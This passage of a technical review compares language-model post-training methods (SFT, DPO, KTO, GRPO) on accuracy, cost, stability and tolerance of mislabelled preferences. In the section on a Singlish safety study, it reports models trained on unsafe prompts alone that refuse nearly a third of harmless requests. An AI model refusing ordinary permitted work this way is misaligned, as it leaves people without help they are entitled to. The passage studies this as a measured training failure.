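| KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 | 83.0 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 80.2 |

GRPO had a much smaller gap between domains than DPO, 3.8 points against 31.8, because it gained so little on Reddit posts. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that GRPO prevents over-specialisation, but the two methods scored almost the same on news articles, so a developer would have no reason to prefer the GRPO model here. DPO improved summaries of Reddit posts by 30 points over SFT, and summaries of news articles by 22 without training on any. When SFT also included news articles, DPO scored 68.5 on them and GRPO scored 60.7. For OLMo, DPO had the smaller gap after SFT on Reddit posts alone, at about −1 point against GRPO's 8.3.

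The choice of training data mattered more. In pseudo-labelling, a larger teacher model writes answers to prompts from the target domain, and training treats them as better than the answers already in the dataset. This raised DPO's win rate on news by 20 points and KTO's by 32, and left all the methods within 5 points of one another. SFT on the teacher's answers alone did best, so preference training added nothing for these summaries. The teacher's better writing explains only a small part of the gain. When the teacher summarised Reddit posts instead of news, DPO's win rate on news was 62.9%, compared with 78.5% when the teacher summarised news. A tenth of the teacher's data worked about as well as all of it.

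On cooking questions, the methods performed similarly, and most results were within a few points of the base model unless training included the teacher's answers. Safety depended more on the method. Without pseudo-labelling, KTO applied directly to OLMo did best on requests about violence: 76.5% of its answers passed an automatic safety check, compared with 58.1% for DPO. Llama trained with GRPO reached 39.5% when its reward model was trained on cybercrime examples, and 95.6% when the reward model was trained on the teacher's preferences about violence.

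DPO could also weaken safety training. OLMo passed the safety check 95.6% of the time after SFT on the teacher's answers, but 63.1% after DPO on preferences from the same teacher. With KTO, the pass rate stayed above 95%. The drop after DPO resembles the fall in refusals that Razin and colleagues observed, although Karouzos and colleagues did not check whether displacement caused it.

The Llama models wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 texts, and the variety score measured how much the summaries differed in meaning. The score was 0.46 after SFT on Reddit posts and 0.24 after DPO. With pseudo-labelling, it fell to 0.07 or 0.08 for the offline methods but only to 0.25 for GRPO. GRPO plausibly kept more variety because it trains the model on its own answers, while DPO and KTO directly imitate the teacher's text. But online training doesn't always protect variety, since entropy collapsed during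 online training on Lanchantin and colleagues' maths problems.

About 10% of the summaries from the pseudo-labelled DPO model followed a template that the teacher used equally often. It began "The article discusses" and went on to what the author argues and recommends. Only 0.2% of human summaries followed it. The judge model evaluated one summary at a time, so it could not penalise the repetition.

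## What does each method cost, and how stable is its training?

Training on answers the model generates as it learns usually works better than training on stored ones, but generating them takes time. In a 2026 comparison, online GRPO took 6 times as long as SFT with one model and 46 times as long with another. DPO and KTO take about the same time to train. Training with any of the three methods can become unstable even when the feedback is correct, often because of a badly chosen setting.

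### What has to fit in memory

A frozen model takes about 2 bytes of memory per parameter. A model in training takes about 16, because the usual optimiser also stores gradients, running averages and a more precise copy of the weights. If every network has 7 billion parameters, the totals are:

| Method | In training | Frozen | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, critic | Reference model, reward model | 252 GB |
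| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference model, reward model | 140 GB |
| GRPO with a program as verifier and no KL penalty | Policy | None | 112 GB |
| DPO or KTO | Policy | Reference model | 126 GB |

Dropping the critic therefore saves up to 112 GB. The saving is smaller if the policy and critic share parameters, which *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) mentions as a common practice. The totals leave out working memory, which grows with the number and length of the answers. GRPO usually also needs a second copy of the policy for fast generation. KTO needs less working memory than DPO at the same batch size, because each DPO example is a pair of answers, so a batch of 32 contains 64 answers.

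DPO can train without keeping the reference model loaded, because its stored answers never change and the software can compute their reference probabilities once beforehand. KTO can also do without a reference model by assuming that the model would give every answer the same probability, but this reduces accuracy somewhat. Ethayarajh and colleagues found this version more sensitive to its settings. Changing λ_D from 1.75 to 1.5 or 2.0 lowered scores on GSM8K and BBH by several points.

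Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the memory all these methods need. It freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, so the optimiser has far less to store. If training starts from the reference model, the frozen weights can also serve as that model.

### Generation and gradient steps

Suppose that running a model over one answer takes 1 unit of computation and computing gradients takes 2 more. DPO then uses 3 units per answer for the policy and 1 for the reference model, or 8 units per pair. KTO uses 12 units on the same two answers because estimating z₀ requires an extra pass through both models for each answer. If the developer sets z₀ to 0, KTO also uses 8.

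With eight answers per prompt, GRPO uses 8 units of compute for generation, 24 for the policy's gradient step and 8 for the reference model. The total is 40, or 48 with a reward model of the same size. By this count, a GRPO prompt takes five or six times as much compute as a DPO pair.

The difference in time can be much larger. A model can process all the tokens of a stored answer in parallel, but it has to generate a new answer one token at a time. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 consecutive steps, and each step requires reading all the model's weights from memory. Answers generated in a batch can share each read, but the batch isn't complete until its longest answer is.

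*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) gives typical settings for DPO and GRPO. A DPO batch held 256 pairs of pre-written answers of up to 8,192 tokens each, or at most about 4 million tokens. A GRPO batch held 128 maths problems with 16 answers each. At up to 12,288 tokens per answer, the policy might have to generate about 25 million tokens before the gradient step.

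Scoring can add to the cost. A program that checks a number costs almost nothing to run, but research reports need a judge that can read them. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), a paper on a research agent, describes a compromise in which a fast model judges every answer and a more expensive one, GPT-4.1, re-judges only the uncertain cases.

DPO and KTO also need generated text if a model writes their training answers, but developers generate that text once and can reuse it in every later run, including runs to find good settings. Semi-online training falls in between, since it generates answers in large, infrequent batches.

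### A controlled comparison at four sizes

Li (2026) measured both cost and accuracy in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*. Li trained Qwen2.5 Instruct models of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on the GSM8K training problems, with the same code, optimiser and learning rate for every method. SFT used the dataset's own solutions, and the preference methods used pairs that the models had generated. GRPO ran online with four answers per problem and no KL penalty. The study's roughly 240 training runs cost an estimated $705 in total.

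These are the percentages of GSM8K test problems that each model solved:

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | not run | 81.4 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| GRPO (online) | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run |

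SimPO is a variant of DPO that has no reference model and compares the average log probability per token.

On the smallest model, GRPO took 183 minutes and DPO took 4, a 46-fold difference. GRPO also used two GPUs instead of one, so it needed about 90 times as many GPU-hours, and it still did slightly worse than DPO. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO did best, beating SFT by 3.6 points and DPO by 8.9. It took 84 minutes, against 14 for SFT and 20 for DPO. Li suggests that the larger model wrote enough correct solutions to learn from. A group gives GRPO no reward signal when its solutions are all correct or all wrong. If every problem were equally hard, this would happen in 41% of groups of four at a 20% success rate but only 24% at a 31% success rate, which fits Li's explanation.

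The factor of 46 is a poor guide to GRPO's training time in general. The larger model trained in less than half the time of the smaller one, though its size should have made it slower, and the paper doesn't explain why. The sixfold difference at 1.5 billion parameters seems more representative, though longer answers or larger groups would increase it.

KTO stayed within about 2 points of DPO on the three smaller models and fell 3.6 points behind on the largest. All methods used a learning rate of 0.000001, about a fifth of what KTO's inventors recommend for it, which may have put KTO at a disadvantage. At 1.5 billion parameters, training took 23 minutes with KTO and 20 with DPO. At 7 billion, it took about 460 minutes with KTO and 360 with DPO, but this comparison is doubtful because another table in the paper lists at most 362 minutes for any offline method on the 7-billion model.

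SimPO went from last place on the smaller models to first on the largest, but much of this depends on formatting, because the scores above count an answer only if it has the expected format. When the scorer accepted other formats on the 7-billion-parameter models, DPO came first with 85.0%, followed by IPO (83.1%), KTO (82.5%), SimPO (81.0%) and SFT (80.3%). The 3-billion-parameter results are even less informative about mathematics. With other formats accepted, that model solved 62.9% of problems before training and between 41% and 44% after SFT, DPO or SimPO. Despite their apparent gains, SFT and DPO therefore left the model solving far fewer problems.

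There are also fewer independent runs than there appear to be, because a bug fed every offline run its examples in the same order whatever the random seed, making repeated runs identical. After fixing it, Li retrained the 1.5-billion-parameter models with three seeds each. DPO's average fell from 51.2 to 49.1 and SimPO's from 43.4 to 38.7, but the ranking did not change. Li did not rerun the 7-billion-parameter models, so each of their offline scores in effect comes from a single run.

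A separate experiment compared DPO with 19 alternative losses, including KTO, in five runs each. None was significantly better than DPO after correcting for the number of comparisons. KTO averaged 50.5% and DPO 49.8%. ORPO, which combines SFT and preference training in one loss, beat DPO by 4.1 points, and DPOP beat it by 3.9. Because the experiment can't confirm even a 4-point gain, it doesn't support Li's conclusion that the choice of loss makes a difference of only about 1 point. The reported variation is also puzzling, because 12 of the 20 losses reached the same final value with all five seeds, yet the accuracy of each still varied between seeds.

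### How far the small-model results carry over

GRPO's lead did not extend to MATH, another maths test, where the five methods tested at 1.5 billion parameters scored between 26.5% and 27.0% and GRPO came fourth. The standard error with 5,000 problems is about 0.6 points, so this is a tie. On three tests of general reasoning, every trained model was within 0.3 points of the untrained one. The methods differed in how well they trained models for GSM8K and its answer format, but there is little sign that they improved broader abilities.

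The ranking of offline methods also changed with model size. SFT was best or nearly best up to 3 billion parameters but last at 7 billion, even under lenient scoring, so results from small models don't reliably predict which method will work best on a large one. The study never ran GRPO on the larger models, so it can't show whether GRPO's lead would grow or disappear there. All the models came from one family, had already been post-trained and wrote short answers. A long reasoning task would change the cost of GRPO and the risk of collapse.

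### KTO and the moving reference point

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO is more sensitive to the learning rate than to any other setting. They say it needs a higher rate than DPO because its rewards tend to be much smaller. They recommend batches of 8 to 128 examples. Developers can also monitor the implied rewards during training. If the rewards for desirable answers fall along with those for undesirable ones, it is a sign that the learning rate is too high.

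KTO's reference point can also make training unstable. Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Safe at the Margins*, a study of safety training in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model derived from Llama 3 on 25,000 examples. Each unsafe prompt came with a refusal as the desirable answer and the model's own unsafe reply as the undesirable one, while each safe prompt had only a desirable answer. Partway through KTO training, the estimate of the KL divergence jumped and the rewards began to oscillate.

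They suspect that the jump made the model concentrate on desirable examples and neglect undesirable ones. KTO's formula shows how this could happen. With β at 0.1 and z₀ at 1, a bad answer with an implied reward of −3 has a gradient weight of 0.024. If z₀ jumps to 20, that weight falls to 0.008. A good answer whose reward has also risen to +20 keeps the maximum weight of 0.025.

Their fix, KTO-S, changes the sign of z₀ according to the sign of the implied reward r. For a desirable answer, the value becomes

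v = λ_D · σ(β(r + S·z₀)), where S is +1 if r is positive and −1 if r is negative

and for an undesirable answer it is λ_U · σ(−β(r + S·z₀)). In both cases the size of the gradient weight now depends on |r| + z₀, so it shrinks for every example as the KL divergence grows. In the example with z₀ at 20, the good answer's weight drops from 0.025 to 0.0018. KTO-S therefore works as an automatic brake. It also gives up KTO's original idea of a standard that a good answer has to beat, because any good answer with a positive reward now counts as a gain.

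Lim and colleagues report that KTO-S converged faster and with smaller swings in KL divergence. It did not produce a clearly better model:

| Training | Toxic replies to unsafe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| KTO | 5.5% | 76.5% | 3.4% |
| KTO-S | 5.1% | 75.2% | 3.9% |
| SFT, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| SFT, then KTO-S | 8.5% | 99.5% | 4.1% |
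| SFT, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| SFT, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |

Running SFT first also prevented the jump in KL divergence. For this model, it worked better than KTO-S, because ordinary KTO after SFT refused fewer safe prompts.

The last two rows show that training curves can be misleading. When trained only on unsafe prompts, KTO converged much faster because refusing always reduced the loss, but the resulting model refused nearly a third of harmless requests. DPO had the same problem because it could not use the unpaired safe examples.

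### DPO's settings

DPO's β affects how far the model may drift from the reference model. It also multiplies the gradient, so it affects how fast the model learns. A pair's weight in the gradient starts at 0.05 when β is 0.1 and at 0.005 when β is 0.01. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that, at a fixed learning rate, drift first rises and then falls as β grows.

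To see why, suppose training on a pair effectively stops once its weight falls to some small value τ. The difference between the two log ratios at that point is

log(β/τ − 1)/β

With τ at 0.01, the difference is 0 nats when β is 0.02, about 28 at 0.046, 22 at 0.1 and 8 at 0.5. It peaks when β is about 4.6τ. Below 2τ, the pair never has enough weight to train on. A developer who lowers β to let the model move further may therefore hardly move it, unless they also raise the learning rate. Adam rescales gradients, which should weaken the effect in practice. The earlier experiments on over-optimisation, in which models drifted furthest at small values of β, presumably used values above the peak.

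The same β can also mean different things in different papers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) copies the DPO settings of OLMo-3-7B, including a β of 5.0, which is 50 times the usual default. The value is probably this high because OLMo's version of DPO divides each log ratio by the answer's length. For a 500-token answer, a β of 5 would then correspond to 0.01 in the standard formula.

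The learning rate has to fall within a fairly narrow range. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 2,540 pairs and found that a rate of 0.00005 caused spikes in the gradients, while 0.000005 was too slow to reach a good result in three passes through the data. A fourth pass caused overfitting and lowered the score by half a point. A β of 0.01 made the model lose some of its earlier ability to follow instructions.

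Reusing someone else's DPO settings is risky. Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, searched a dense grid of settings on several sizes of one model family. The best learning rate varied with model size, and good settings for one dataset did not transfer to another. The settings with the lowest validation loss often didn't have the best benchmark scores, which agrees with the over-optimisation experiments. DPO was less sensitive to its settings in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), where changing β or the learning rate had only modest effects. That model had already had nine passes of SFT, and its task was paraphrase detection, which only requires choosing a label.

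DPO's results can vary from run to run even with fixed settings. In Li's corrected runs with a 3-billion-parameter model, two seeds gave 16.5% and 12.4%.

### How GRPO collapses

GRPO training most often fails because the model's outputs lose entropy, as happened in the DAPO team's early runs. More and more groups then provide no training signal. *STARE* (2026) describes this as a limit on the number of useful training steps and reports that raising the sampling temperature only delays the collapse.

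Too much SFT can stall the GRPO training that follows. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) compared models that had received 1 and 5.8 passes of SFT. Ten steps into GRPO, the model with one pass had 4.3 times the token entropy of the other, and by step 400 the ratio had grown to 12.3. The overtrained model wrote eight nearly identical answers per prompt, and its updates shrank almost to nothing.

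Another kind of collapse is more abrupt. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) traces it to updates that penalise wrong answers to which the policy assigns high probability. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.90, the combined probability of all other tokens rises tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.10, and the increase may go to nonsense tokens. This resembles the likelihood displacement seen in DPO. The paper's method, LGPO, skips updates on very likely answers. Skipping the same number of updates at random led to collapse within 100 steps, which is good evidence that it matters which updates are skipped, not just how many.

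Entropy can therefore fall too far or become unstable, and GRPO has no mechanism to correct it in either direction, according to *Targeted Exploration via Unified Entropy Control for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). DAPO's higher clipping limit helps keep entropy from falling too far. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that the usual limit of 0.2 mostly affected words that start a new line of reasoning, such as "therefore", "if" and "but", while a limit of 0.28 mostly affected common words such as "is" and "the". The best limit was 0.32 for their 4-billion-parameter model and 0.28 for their 8-billion-parameter model. For base models, a higher limit made little difference to entropy and reduced accuracy.

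Another cause of instability, according to *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is the choice between two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16. BF16 rounds about eight times more coarsely, so the program that generates answers and the one that computes gradients can assign different probabilities to the same token. GRPO's ratio between new and old probabilities is then wrong before the policy has changed. Some failures may be faults in the code. In Li's study, a GRPO variant called CISPO scored 0.15% on the smallest model, and its KL divergence came out as an invalid number.

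Answer length can drift even without the bias that Dr. GRPO removes. When Liu, Liu and colleagues trained instruction-tuned models, a growing share of the overlong answers repeated themselves without stopping. Filtering out answers that hit the length limit when computing the loss kept this share low. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the filter also improved accuracy, but with 20,000 it helped much less, because most of the answers it removed were useless repetition.

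*Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) notes that a method may collapse later only because it learns more slowly, and therefore compares runs when they have reached the same training score.

### Long tasks without a critic

GRPO's lack of a critic to judge each step may matter more for agents that search the web, which may act dozens of times before getting a reward, than for short answers. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) cites experiments in which GRPO's reward collapsed suddenly on tasks with repeated tool use, while PPO was steadier in comparable settings. The paper attributes the collapse to a form of likelihood displacement, and other researchers attribute it to very unlikely wrong answers or mismatched software, so the missing critic may be only part of the reason.

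de Oliveira and colleagues isolated the critic better, but outside language. They compared PPO with GRPO and other critic-free methods on five classical control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a simulated robot run, with ten seeds each. PPO did substantially better on all of them except the short pole-balancing task. On HalfCheetah, a running task that never ends early, no critic-free method learned anything until the researchers made distant rewards count for less.

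This is at best suggestive evidence for language models. The groups came from parallel simulations, which don't necessarily share a starting point the way answers to one prompt do. PPO also updated its policy after every 128 steps of each simulation, while the critic-free methods updated theirs only at the end of an episode. On a task with 1,000-step episodes, that gives PPO about eight times as many rounds of updates from the same amount of experience.

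### Using the methods in sequence

Developers often use both DPO and GRPO. *WildTrace* (2026) describes SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three typical parts of a modern recipe. The usual order, as in Tülu 3, is to run the offline stages, which need less compute, before online training.

*Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small language model trained first by distillation, in which it learned from a larger model's outputs, and then with a short DPO run. The developers then alternated reinforcement learning with brief rounds of SFT on selected data. They intended SFT to introduce new abilities and reinforcement learning to sharpen them, with high learning rates and relatively few of the compute-heavy updates. They also averaged the weights of models from different stages.

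*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) reverses the order, with GRPO before DPO. After SFT on 4.4 million examples, its developers ran five stages of GRPO against a reward model, using about 169,000 prompts. They finished with DPO on about 1,000 pairs of the model's own answers. At 32 pairs per batch, that is roughly 31 updates, so DPO made a small correction to one specific behaviour. *Marco DeepResearch* describes only SFT and GRPO. None of these recipes includes KTO.

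Such reports show what worked for one team, but they can't show what each stage contributed, because each stage trains a model that earlier stages have already changed. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this by training the same models along five paths: SFT alone, and SFT followed by DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. The developers' recipes include no such comparison, so they don't settle whether DPO should come before or after GRPO.

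## What do wrong preference labels do to DPO and KTO?

A wrong label trains DPO to make the worse answer more likely and the better one less likely. It trains KTO to make a good answer less likely or a bad one more likely. Both methods can usually tolerate a modest share of random errors, because the correct labels outnumber them. KTO should cope better in principle, since its loss gives little weight to examples that strongly contradict what the policy has learned. But a literature search found no experiment that trains KTO and DPO on the same flipped labels, so the claim that KTO handles noise better rests mainly on theory and indirect evidence.

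### How much a wrong label counts

DPO gives the most weight to labels that conflict most with what the policy has learned, while KTO gives them almost none. Suppose a labeler chose the wrong answer in one pair, but the policy has learned from other pairs to favour the right one, so the pair's margin, after scaling by β, is −5. DPO's gradient multiplies β by 0.993 for this pair, close to the maximum of 1 and about twice the 0.5 that every pair gets at the start of training. For an answer whose label conflicts equally with the policy, 5 below the reference point, KTO's factor is 0.007, against a maximum of 0.25.

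Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this fading of the weight, or saturation, can help with real feedback, because a "desirable" answer with a very low implied reward may be mislabeled.

The comparison at −5 somewhat overstates KTO's advantage, because DPO's margin is a difference between two answers, whereas KTO measures each answer separately. If the two answers lie 2.5 on either side of the reference point, KTO's factor for each is 0.070, which is still 14 times smaller than DPO's.

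Some evidence suggests that badly fitting examples are often mislabelled. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, flipped 40% of the labels used to train a reward model. Of the 40% of pairs with the highest loss, 78% had flipped labels. With fewer errors in the data, more of the high-loss pairs would be correctly labelled but difficult. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, flipped 20% of labels and used the policy's margins to judge which labels were wrong. At the end of training, a flipped pair looked more suspicious than an unflipped one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

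### Protection comes late

At the start of training, all implied rewards are zero, and KTO gives every example the same factor, 0.25, whether its label is right or wrong. If a developer splits preference pairs into single examples for KTO, KTO's first update points in the same direction as DPO's, so a flipped pair does the same relative damage under both methods.

The weight also falls slowly. With β at 0.1, an answer must be 17.6 nats below the reference point before its weight halves, compared with 3.5 nats with β at 0.5. In a single pass through the data, training uses each label only once. Wrong labels near the beginning have full weight, and later ones lose weight only if the policy has already learned enough from similar examples.

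An experiment with DPO variants suggests how much this matters. PLC-DPO, Cho and colleagues' method, also relies on the policy's margins to find wrong labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared it with DPO after one and two passes. These are win rates against a DPO model trained for two passes on clean labels:

| Method | One pass, clean labels | One pass, hardest noise condition | Two passes, clean labels | Two passes, hardest noise condition |
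|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.8 | 26.4 | 50.0 | 34.5 |
| PLC-DPO | 48.5 | 32.6 | 53.8 | 54.0 |

Noise lowered PLC-DPO's score by 16 points after one pass, compared with 11 for DPO, but did not lower it after two passes. The experiment did not include KTO, but KTO's protection depends on the same signal and may also need a second pass. Cho and colleagues found something similar. When they removed the stages that delay PLC-DPO's corrections until the margins become informative, its average win rate against DPO fell from 59.0% to 48.9%.

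KTO's loss also treats a wrong label the same as a correct one that is hard to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may therefore underfit complex data, and suggest a lower β and more passes over the data. But lowering β removes most of the protection against wrong labels. An answer 50 nats below the reference point gets 3% of the maximum weight when β is 0.1, and 79% when β is 0.02.

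Systematic errors are a worse problem because KTO gives less weight to labels that contradict the policy. This limits the effect of rare errors, but it can also keep common errors from being corrected. For example, if most labelers mistake length for quality and the policy learns to write long answers, KTO will give less weight to a careful labeler's approval of a short answer.

### When people contradict each other

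KTO's other theoretical argument concerns pairs that people label in opposite ways. Theorem 4.3 in the KTO paper considers a prompt with only two possible answers, A and B. A share p of the labels, more than half, favours A. DPO's loss is lowest when the margin equals log(p/(1 − p)), so its optimal policy satisfies

π(A)/π(B) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/β) · π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)

If 60% of labels favour A over B, the odds p/(1 − p) are 1.5. With β at 0.1, DPO's optimum multiplies the reference model's odds on A by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. B stays the likelier answer if the reference model makes it more than 58 times as likely as A (a gap of 4 nats). With β at 0.5, that threshold falls to 2.25 times. If the reference model makes B 100 times as likely as A, DPO's optimum gives A a probability of 37% with β at 0.1 and 2% with β at 0.5.

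KTO behaves differently because it pushes a given answer equally hard whether the label is good or bad. Out of ten labels, six push A up and four push it down, for a net of two pushes up for A and two down for B. As long as λ_D = λ_U, every update makes A more likely relative to B, whatever the reference model prefers. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that KTO has better worst-case outcomes when feedback is contradictory.

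One objection is that DPO's result is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 60–40 split means that A's reward is only 0.41 higher than B's. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy therefore shifts the log-odds towards A by only about 4 nats from the reference model's. PPO would have the same optimum if its reward model fitted the labels perfectly. Whether this counts as a failure depends on how much the developer trusts the reference model. A developer who trusts it less can lower β, and at 0.05 the threshold rises to about 3,300 to 1.

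The theorem also compares where DPO ends up with the direction of KTO's next step. DPO's first step favours A as well. In the 100-to-1 example, A has to gain 4.6 nats on B to become equally likely, and DPO stops after 4.05. KTO would continue past that point, but a short run could easily end before reaching it.

If KTO training continued indefinitely, the policy would give A almost every time, even if only 51% of labels favoured it. With the same majority and β at 0.1, DPO would multiply the odds on A by just 1.5. KTO's result is better if the other 49% of labels are mistakes, but it overrides the preferences of nearly half the population if those labels reflect real differences in taste. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that favouring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness, and that widespread use could make people's preferences more uniform.

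Whether KTO follows the majority also depends on the weights. With λ_D at 1.33 and λ_U at 1, which is within the recommended range for balanced data, KTO is certain to follow the majority only if it is above 57%. With a smaller majority, training also pushes B up on balance, and the policy can settle on a mixture of the two answers.

How often the theorem matters in practice is unclear. A preference of 58 to 1 is small for whole answers. If each token lowers an answer's log-probability by about 1 nat, a 300-token answer is 100 nats less likely than a 200-token one just because it is longer. Real text therefore meets the condition easily, but the odds between two specific texts are a poor guide to which kind of answer users will usually see.

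### What random flips do in theory

For random errors, the effect on DPO's optimum has a simple formula. *ROPO* (2024) proves that if P is the true probability that people prefer the first answer, and each label flips with probability η, DPO's optimum fits

P + (1 − 2P) · η

In the earlier example, flipping 20% of labels turned a 90% preference into 74%. This lowers the ideal margin from 2.2 to 1.05, so with β at 0.1 the log ratios should differ by about 10 nats instead of 22. The paper concludes that DPO is not noise-tolerant, because its optimum changes with the flip rate. But flip rates below one half preserve the order of the answers, so the effect is much like that of a larger β.

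That result describes a policy fitted perfectly to unlimited labels. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study a more realistic case, a limited number of training steps on a limited number of pairs. Their theorem covers DPO, IPO and SLiC but not KTO. It assumes two types of example, for which the model's internal vectors cluster around two different directions. If the directions are far enough apart, the share of new pairs that the policy ranks wrongly is, with high probability, at most

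c · exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ)))

for any flip rate ε up to

1/2 − O(((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N/N))

Here d is the length of the vectors, γ measures how tightly they cluster, N is the number of examples and c is a constant. The first formula does not include the flip rate, so random errors do not change the guarantee on accuracy as long as the flip rate stays below the limit. More data moves that limit closer to 50%.

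Noisy labels therefore require more data. The number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithmic factors. Compared with clean labels, a flip rate of 10% requires about 1.6 times as many examples, 20% requires 2.8 times, 30% requires 6 times and 40% requires 25 times. Clustering also matters a great deal. With 512-dimensional vectors, the exponential is 0.00004 when γ is 0.5 but 0.47 when γ is 0.125, and a bound near 0.5 guarantees almost nothing.

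Im and Li also analyse labels that become less reliable as the true rewards of two answers get closer, which describes human uncertainty better than random flips do. If the reward gap is 2, the better answer is labelled as preferred 88% of the time at their uncertainty level of 1 and 62% at a level of 4. The guarantees are nearly the same as for random flips.

Im and Li tested the theory by training Llama-3.1-8B on sets of statements from Anthropic that probe a model's attitudes. The model's vectors separated the two types of statement well in a set about "acausal trades", a form of cooperation without communication, and poorly in one about removing safety precautions (18.3 against 5.1 on their measure). They raised the flip rate from 0 to 50% in steps of 5 points, with ten runs at each. Accuracy held up to higher flip rates on the well-separated set, while on the other it moved towards a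 steady linear decline at much lower flip rates. DPO, IPO and SLiC all showed this pattern.

Results also depended on the model. The instruction-tuned version separated the statements better and was more robust to noise than the base version, while a 3-billion-parameter model did worse on both. Im and Li suggest measuring separation before training and using a noise-aware loss if separation is poor. The check takes little compute, but their experiments measured only how often the policy ranked two responses correctly. Two long chat answers of similar quality are probably closer to the poorly separated case.

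### Losses designed for wrong labels

Two well-known variants of DPO build a flip rate ε into the loss. Conservative DPO (cDPO) applies label smoothing, which treats every label as correct with probability 1 − ε:

L_cDPO = (1 − ε) · L_DPO(y_w, y_l) + ε · L_DPO(y_l, y_w)

The second term is DPO's loss with the label reversed. With ε at 0.2, the full loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Like IPO, it therefore has a finite target, and training reduces any margin above that target.

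Robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the formula as

L_rDPO = [(1 − ε) · L_DPO(y_w, y_l) − ε · L_DPO(y_l, y_w)] / (1 − 2ε)

The subtraction cancels the effect of the errors on average. For a pair with a margin of 1 in favour of the truly better answer, DPO's loss is 0.313 with the right label and 1.313 with the wrong one. With ε at 0.2, rDPO's loss is −0.020 with the right label and 1.647 with the wrong one. If 80% of labels are right, rDPO's average loss is 0.8 × (−0.020) + 0.2 × 1.647 = 0.313, the same as DPO's loss with clean labels.

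The two corrections change the strength of each update in opposite ways. The table shows the factor that multiplies β in the gradient, with ε at 0.2. A positive factor pushes the policy towards the recorded label. For KTO, the first column is the distance of one desirable answer from the reference point.

| Scaled margin | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.793 | 1.327 | 0.007 |
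| −2 | 0.881 | 0.681 | 1.214 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.833 | 0.250 |
| +2 | 0.119 | −0.081 | 0.453 | 0.105 |
| +5 | 0.007 | −0.193 | 0.340 | 0.007 |

Neither cDPO nor rDPO ignores a suspicious label the way KTO does. cDPO mostly limits how far the policy can widen the margin on pairs it already ranks as labelled. rDPO makes larger updates on every pair, including the mislabelled ones, and relies on errors cancelling across many examples, which may not happen if a large network memorises individual pairs. If every copy of a pair has the same label, rDPO's loss falls without limit as the margin grows. Both methods also assume that the developer knows ε and that it is the same for every pair.

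ROPO needs no such assumption about individual pairs. It combines a loss that gives suspicious pairs less weight with repeated filtering of the data, which makes it the closest of these methods to KTO's saturation. Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), adds a parameter that controls how much influence each pair has. PLC-DPO can also reverse a label. It compares each pair's margin with the recent average and treats the pair as a mixture of correct, flipped and tied. In Cho and colleagues' tests without added noise, giving uncertain pairs less weight won 53.4% of comparisons with DPO, while the full method won 59.0%. A flipped label still carries information if the policy can detect the flip, but KTO discards that information.

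### How far DPO falls

Experiments disagree about how much damage random flips do. *TUR-DPO* (2026) measured win rates on GSM8K, and *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compared answers to planning questions with those of PaLM 2-L, a Google model. Zhang and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF and counted ties as half a win. These are the results for ordinary DPO:

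| Test | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 58.7 | 56.2 | 47.6 | 42.1 |
| Planning questions | not reported | 83.0 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| Helpfulness | 86.0 | not reported | 83.5 | not reported |
| Harmlessness | 71.0 | not reported | 69.5 | not reported |

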